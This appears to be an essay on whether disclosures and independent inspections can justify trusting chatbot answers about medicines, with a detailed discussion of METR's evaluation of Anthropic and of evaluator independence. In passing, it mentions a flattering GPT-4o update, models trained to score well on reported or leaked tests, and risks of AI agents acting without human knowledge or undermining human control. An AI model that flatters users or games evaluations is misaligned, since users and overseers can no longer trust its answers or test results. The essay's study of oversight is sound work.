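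Public bodies that buy AI have more reason to read what vendors tell them, but the answers they get vary a lot. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines what AI vendors told public-sector buyers and scores their answers about training data from 1 to 3. One company that sells software for detecting objects in cities scored 1 because it had told buyers only that its data was proprietary, legally collected and better than industry standards. A company selling a writing tool scored 3 for explaining that it trains on a random, anonymised sample of text from users of its free accounts. The federal requirement for a model card could produce either kind of answer.

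### If users don't read disclosures

The most common objection to disclosure is that ordinary people ignore it. Shen and colleagues cite the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people find the large amount of mandatory information neither comprehensible nor useful. A patient who doesn't open the link under a chatbot's answer won't look up a training summary either.

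Defenders of disclosure reply that experts and journalists can read the disclosures on the woman's behalf. Disclosure can also help people who never hear about it, if companies change their products before publishing. When the US made food companies list trans fat on labels from 2006, many of them changed their recipes, which helped even shoppers who never read the labels. Similarly, having to publish an error rate for questions about medicines might push chatbot companies to lower it. For a reliabilist, a lower error rate would be enough to improve the woman's justification. An internalist would want her at least to know that somebody was checking.

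Trans fat was a good subject for a label because the amount is a single number that everyone wants to be low. A paragraph about data sources gives companies nothing obvious to compete on. The trans fat example is therefore a much stronger argument for publishing accuracy figures than for the data summaries that the law now requires.

Food labels also show that disclosures can be inaccurate when nobody verifies them. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration sampled products at random in 1994, 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The agency later stopped this kind of sampling, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Training data is harder to check than vitamin content, because a laboratory can analyse food but nobody can recover a full list of a model's sources by questioning it. Accuracy claims are easier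 to check, at least for someone who can question the same version of the model. California and the EU have made companies publish information about training data, which outsiders find harder to verify than accuracy.

### What publication cannot explain

A second objection is that disclosure can end secrecy but not intrinsic opacity. Anyone who accepts Schneider's condition that somebody must understand how an answer arose will therefore think disclosure leaves the main problem unsolved. Durán would be less troubled, because he would look instead at the tests, the methods and the developers' expertise, and a company could publish information about all three.

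Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) argue in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that a user needs what they call epistemic access, the ability to inspect, question and challenge the particular answer she receives. Documentation doesn't provide this, and neither does a list of citations, unless she can tell which source supports which claim and why the system chose that source. She also needs to know when an answer is uncertain and what to do about it.

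This seems right about what would help the woman most when she asks. A chatbot that showed her the sentence in the leaflet it based its yes on would help her more than any document on the company's website. But she couldn't learn from that sentence whether the chatbot usually finds the right leaflet, or whether the company had changed the model overnight. For that she needs general facts about the system, which only the company or someone who tests it can provide.

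### Transparency and expert judgement

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a different objection in *Transparency Is Surveillance*, which is about experts in general, not AI. When the public demands explanations, experts have to give reasons that non-experts can understand, but many of their real reasons depend on training the public lacks. Some experts will then invent reasons for the public, as Onora O'Neill had already argued. Nguyen thinks others will do something worse and start making only decisions they can justify to outsiders. They will seem more accountable but will have stopped using much of their expertise.

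OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts, which shows how this could happen at an AI company. If a company had to defend every release with published scores, it might give such doubts even less weight. It might also train its models to do well on whichever tests it had to report and neglect everything else.

Nguyen accepts that transparency exposes corruption and bias, and he thinks societies have to make a painful compromise between exposing them and letting experts use their skill. With chatbots, how painful the compromise is depends on what companies have to disclose. They can publish facts such as the date of a model change, the text of a system prompt or the name of a sponsor without anybody having to simplify their reasoning. His argument applies much more strongly to rules that make a company justify its decisions in public, for example by explaining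 why it considered a model good enough to release.

The problem is smaller if companies explain such decisions to other experts, who can follow more of the reasoning. The EU does something like this by reserving test results for the authorities. The woman with the two medicines then has to hope that the AI Office asks for the results, understands them and acts on them, and she may never hear what it found.

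## What independent inspection can and cannot repair

An inspector who published her findings would help the woman with the two medicines more than an authority that keeps its test results private. The woman wouldn't have to understand the tests, only have good reason to think that somebody competent had examined the chatbot and would have reported a serious fault. People rely on one another like this all the time because, as Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), nobody has the time or ability to master every subject.

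Her belief would then be justified indirectly, through her trust in the inspector. But an inspector who knows no pharmacology may ask only easy questions. An inspector who is given a special demonstration version will test the wrong system, and one who needs the company's goodwill may play down the findings. Even an excellent inspection is useless to the woman if the company keeps the report secret or has since replaced the model. So the inspector needs competence, independence and access to the version the public uses, and somebody has to publish the findings and repeat the inspection when the model changes.

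An invented example shows how much independence matters. Suppose the woman thinks it equally likely that her chatbot is or isn't accurate enough to rely on. A strict inspector passes 95% of accurate chatbots and 20% of inaccurate ones, so a pass should raise her confidence from 50% to 83%. A lenient inspector, whose certificate might look identical, also passes 95% of accurate chatbots but passes 80% of inaccurate ones, so a pass should raise her confidence only to 54%.

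A company can also make a strict inspector's pass weaker evidence by choosing which results to publish. If it orders three inspections with independent errors and publishes only the passes, an inaccurate chatbot has a 49% chance of getting at least one. Someone who sees a single certificate should then be only 67% confident that the chatbot is accurate, and can't calculate this without knowing how many inspections the company ordered.

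### Schneider's external boards

Schneider wants the law to require external safety boards with regular access to the most widely used models. The boards would review psychological profiling, unexpected new behaviour, how easily outsiders can manipulate a model, and its use of adaptive language. Companies would have to report users' problems to the boards as well as to their own safety experts. The boards would oversee how well companies dealt with those problems and help write clearer user agreements. Schneider also proposes international safety agreements, better public education, and a rule that companies must get a user's specific consent before storing a profile of her personality.

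Regular review is a sensible response to the challenge of diachronic justification, because a permanent board could do the "further study" that each new version needs. Sending complaints to the board is also a good idea. When server faults made Claude worse in August 2025, users began complaining weeks before Anthropic opened its investigation. A board that received those complaints could have started asking questions earlier.

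But Schneider doesn't say who would appoint the boards or pay for them. She also doesn't list factual accuracy among the things to review, although a board that reviews a model's behaviour could include it. No board could yet meet her demand that somebody understand how a model produced an answer.

### What each kind of access can establish

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Stephen Casper and colleagues, sets out the usual distinctions between kinds of access. An inspector with black-box access can only put questions to a model and read the answers. Grey-box access lets her examine some of the model's internals. White-box access lets her examine the weights and the activity inside the model, and also retrain it. Outside-the-box access, as the paper calls it, lets her see how the company built and tested the model, including its training data, code and internal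 results. The table applies these distinctions to questions about medicines.

| What the inspector can use | What she could establish | What she would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | How often it answered her questions correctly that day | Which version answered, and whether it had trained on her questions |
| A named version, with its system prompt and the probabilities it gives to possible words | How accurate that version is, and whether those probabilities match its accuracy | Why it fails, and on which untested questions |
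| The weights | Whether the model recognised the medicines in particular cases, and some faults that ordinary questions would miss | Most of the computation |
| Training data, internal records and staff | Whether the test questions were in the training data, which faults the company knows about, and how it tests updates | Anything the company didn't record or won't show her |

Casper and colleagues argue that questioning a model is not enough on its own for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the model's weights can search far more efficiently for inputs that make it fail than one who has to guess them. This matters most for failures that are rare but disastrous.

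For everyday questions about medicines, access to the weights helps an inspector much less. A pharmacist with a reference book can measure the chatbot's error rate without anyone's permission. The company's records would help her more, especially its logs of real conversations, because Bean and colleagues found that people who consulted a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot did alone. An inspector could draw a random sample of health conversations, remove the names, and ask pharmacists to grade both the users' messages and the chatbot's replies, but only with the company's cooperation.

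Some inspectors now work inside the companies. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. An inspector inside the company can ask staff what a number means, and may hear about things she wouldn't have known to request.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

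In its largest published inspection of this kind, METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Few other cases show in such detail what an inspector can learn and what the public then gets to read, although the subject has little to do with anyone's medicines.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its study of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they couldn't freely explore Anthropic's internal systems. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked nor got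 the chance to try the models. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the study it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Their main estimate, from an index that combines many benchmarks, was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but was far from certain.

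METR's access improved the estimate because the scores of unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, and nobody could have learned this by watching public releases. METR's expertise helped too. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but Brinsa reports that METR treated this as very loose evidence. An employee who sets up experiments 12 times faster may still have to wait for each one to run, and many of them may lead nowhere.

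### What Anthropic removed

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that it could freely share its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and its stated reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. METR had the right to tell readers that information had been removed and whether the findings depended on it. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, so readers have to take METR's word for much of the argument.

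A committee of British MPs then asked for the full text. White (2026), who heads the company's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter headed *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied that day under the same heading, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne argued that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish the evidence but doesn't stop the company from showing it to a committee in private.

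METR also reviewed what Anthropic had told the public in August. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than double. The confidential version, which METR could read, gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

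METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the public report understated how far the models had advanced. The wording that METR criticised may not have been false, and even a member of the public who read it closely could not have noticed the problem.

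In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report, which rested partly on a staff survey, and found that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate to support its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It still accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests.

### Can an invited inspector be independent?

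*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that METR can't be one. Gyges cites METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Accounting rules would generally disqualify an auditor who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at will. Banks can't remove the supervisors who work inside them, although Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to those supervisors.

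METR took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It also published findings that embarrassed Anthropic, which an inspector doing the company a favour would probably have left out.

Still, METR depends on Anthropic for access, and it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Anthropic says evaluators should be financially and operationally independent of the companies they evaluate. METR meets the financial part of that standard better than the operational part.

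Some of METR's engagements gave the company even more control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes a fairly light review that METR based only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but when a company has a veto, readers also need to know whether the company has ever used it.

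Companies can also refuse inspection. Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. In a written answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a British minister said that the government's AI Security Institute maintains a strong relationship with Anthropic and continues to test the world's most capable models before their release. These accounts can both be true, but if the company can refuse, the institute's testing depends partly on which models the company is willing to submit.

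Gyges's criticism is strongest if an inspector's job is to stop a company from doing something, since METR has no power to do that. It is weaker if the job is to provide evidence, because people can learn from an inspector's report just as they learn from a review by a restaurant critic who can't close the kitchen. But readers need to know whether the company can bar the inspector after a bad report.

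### What financial auditing adds

Investors rely on auditors much as the woman would rely on an inspector. They read a short opinion on a company's accounts and never see the auditor's working papers. So METR's opinion isn't worthless just because the public can't see most of the evidence. But investors also have accounting standards that specify what a company must report, auditing standards that specify what the auditor must check, and, in the US, a public board that inspects the auditors.

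Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to rely heavily on auditing AI companies. The companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public.

That is a good argument about loss of control, but it applies much less to drug interactions. Inspectors could check a model's answers against existing reference works and report the result as a standardised claim, such as "This version answered 98% of these 3,000 questions correctly." They currently do the harder job of assessing loss of control.

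Even mature auditing sometimes fails. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work, so a strict audit could have cost Andersen a lot of money. Congress responded in 2002 by banning auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. It also created the public board and had a committee of independent directors choose the auditor instead of the managers, but the audited company still pays the auditor. In Germany, EY approved the accounts of the payments company Wirecard for years, until it emerged in 2020 that €1.9 billion was missing and had probably never existed.

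Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

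The same arrangement could work for chatbots. Companies would pay into a fund, somebody else would assign the inspectors, and a second team would recheck a sample of the results. Rechecking might even be easier than it is with pollution, because the company could keep the inspected version available, whereas pollution can disperse before the second visit.

### What the rules require

American companies have so far made only voluntary promises. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The companies will therefore hire their own auditors, as Enron did. Minimum standards for the companies'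 internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before they have standards to audit against.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

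- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Government evaluators would address Gyges's complaint about revocable access, since a company couldn't dismiss them for an awkward finding. But they might be less independent of politicians. An administration that wants models to be "truth-seeking" by its own definition could pressure the evaluators it employs.

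The EU already has such powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether a company is obeying the law when the company's documents don't show this. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through the interface programmers use or by other means, and it can appoint independent experts to do the work. The Office still needs people who can test models, and METR is among those who give it technical help. Few organisations have these skills, so the same people may end up both advising the regulator and relying on the companies' goodwill.

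### Severe dangers or everyday answers?

Nearly all of this inspection concerns severe dangers, so a chatbot that misses one drug interaction in fifty could pass all of it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of catastrophic risks, such as AI agents operating without human knowledge, for which METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The congressional proposals are about dangerous models, and the AI Office also seems likely to start with safety and security.

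Inspectors have good reasons to start with catastrophic risks, especially when so few people can do the work. But a user who hears that independent experts have examined her chatbot and found the risk low may take this as a reason to believe what it says about her medicines, even if the experts never asked it about medicines.

News reports can make the misunderstanding worse. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says METR found that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits METR's explicit restriction to well-specified tasks.

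Inspections for severe dangers still give the woman a little indirect evidence. If an inspector finds that a company's public statements match its private records, she has some reason to trust its other statements, including any accuracy figures it publishes. METR's review of the August report is mildly discouraging because the company's public wording was more reassuring than its private wording, though its central estimate was much the same in both.

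A health service or a pharmacists' association could legally test public chatbots on medicines now. It would have the expertise in medicines that AI evaluators lack, and no reason to please the companies. But unless the companies cooperated, it would not know which version it had tested or whether the model had been trained on its questions. A law requiring companies to give such testers a named version and a list of changes would demand much less than most current proposals.

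### How long a finding lasts

METR published its view of Anthropic's July models on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date its assessment covered. That is quick for such detailed work, but slow compared with how often a chatbot can change. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. At that rate, an eleven-week inspection would, on average, take longer than a version lasts.

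An inspector can partly deal with this by automating the repeatable work. Once pharmacists have agreed on the right answers to several thousand questions, she can test every new version on a fresh random selection within hours. She would have to keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, or companies could train on them.

An inspector can also examine how the company tests its updates, which probably changes more slowly than the models do. If she finds that the company always checks accuracy by subject and holds back any update that fails, users have some reason to trust the next version before anyone outside has examined it. But the GPT-4o update that flattered users had gone through OpenAI's tests, none of which measured sycophancy. An inspector who had approved the procedure might have missed the same gap, so she would still need to test the new version.

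The woman would see the test result only if it appeared where she reads the chatbot's answer. A line under the answer could give the version tested, the inspector, the date and the score on questions about drug interactions. She could then see within seconds whether anyone independent had tested the chatbot she was using on the kind of question she had asked.
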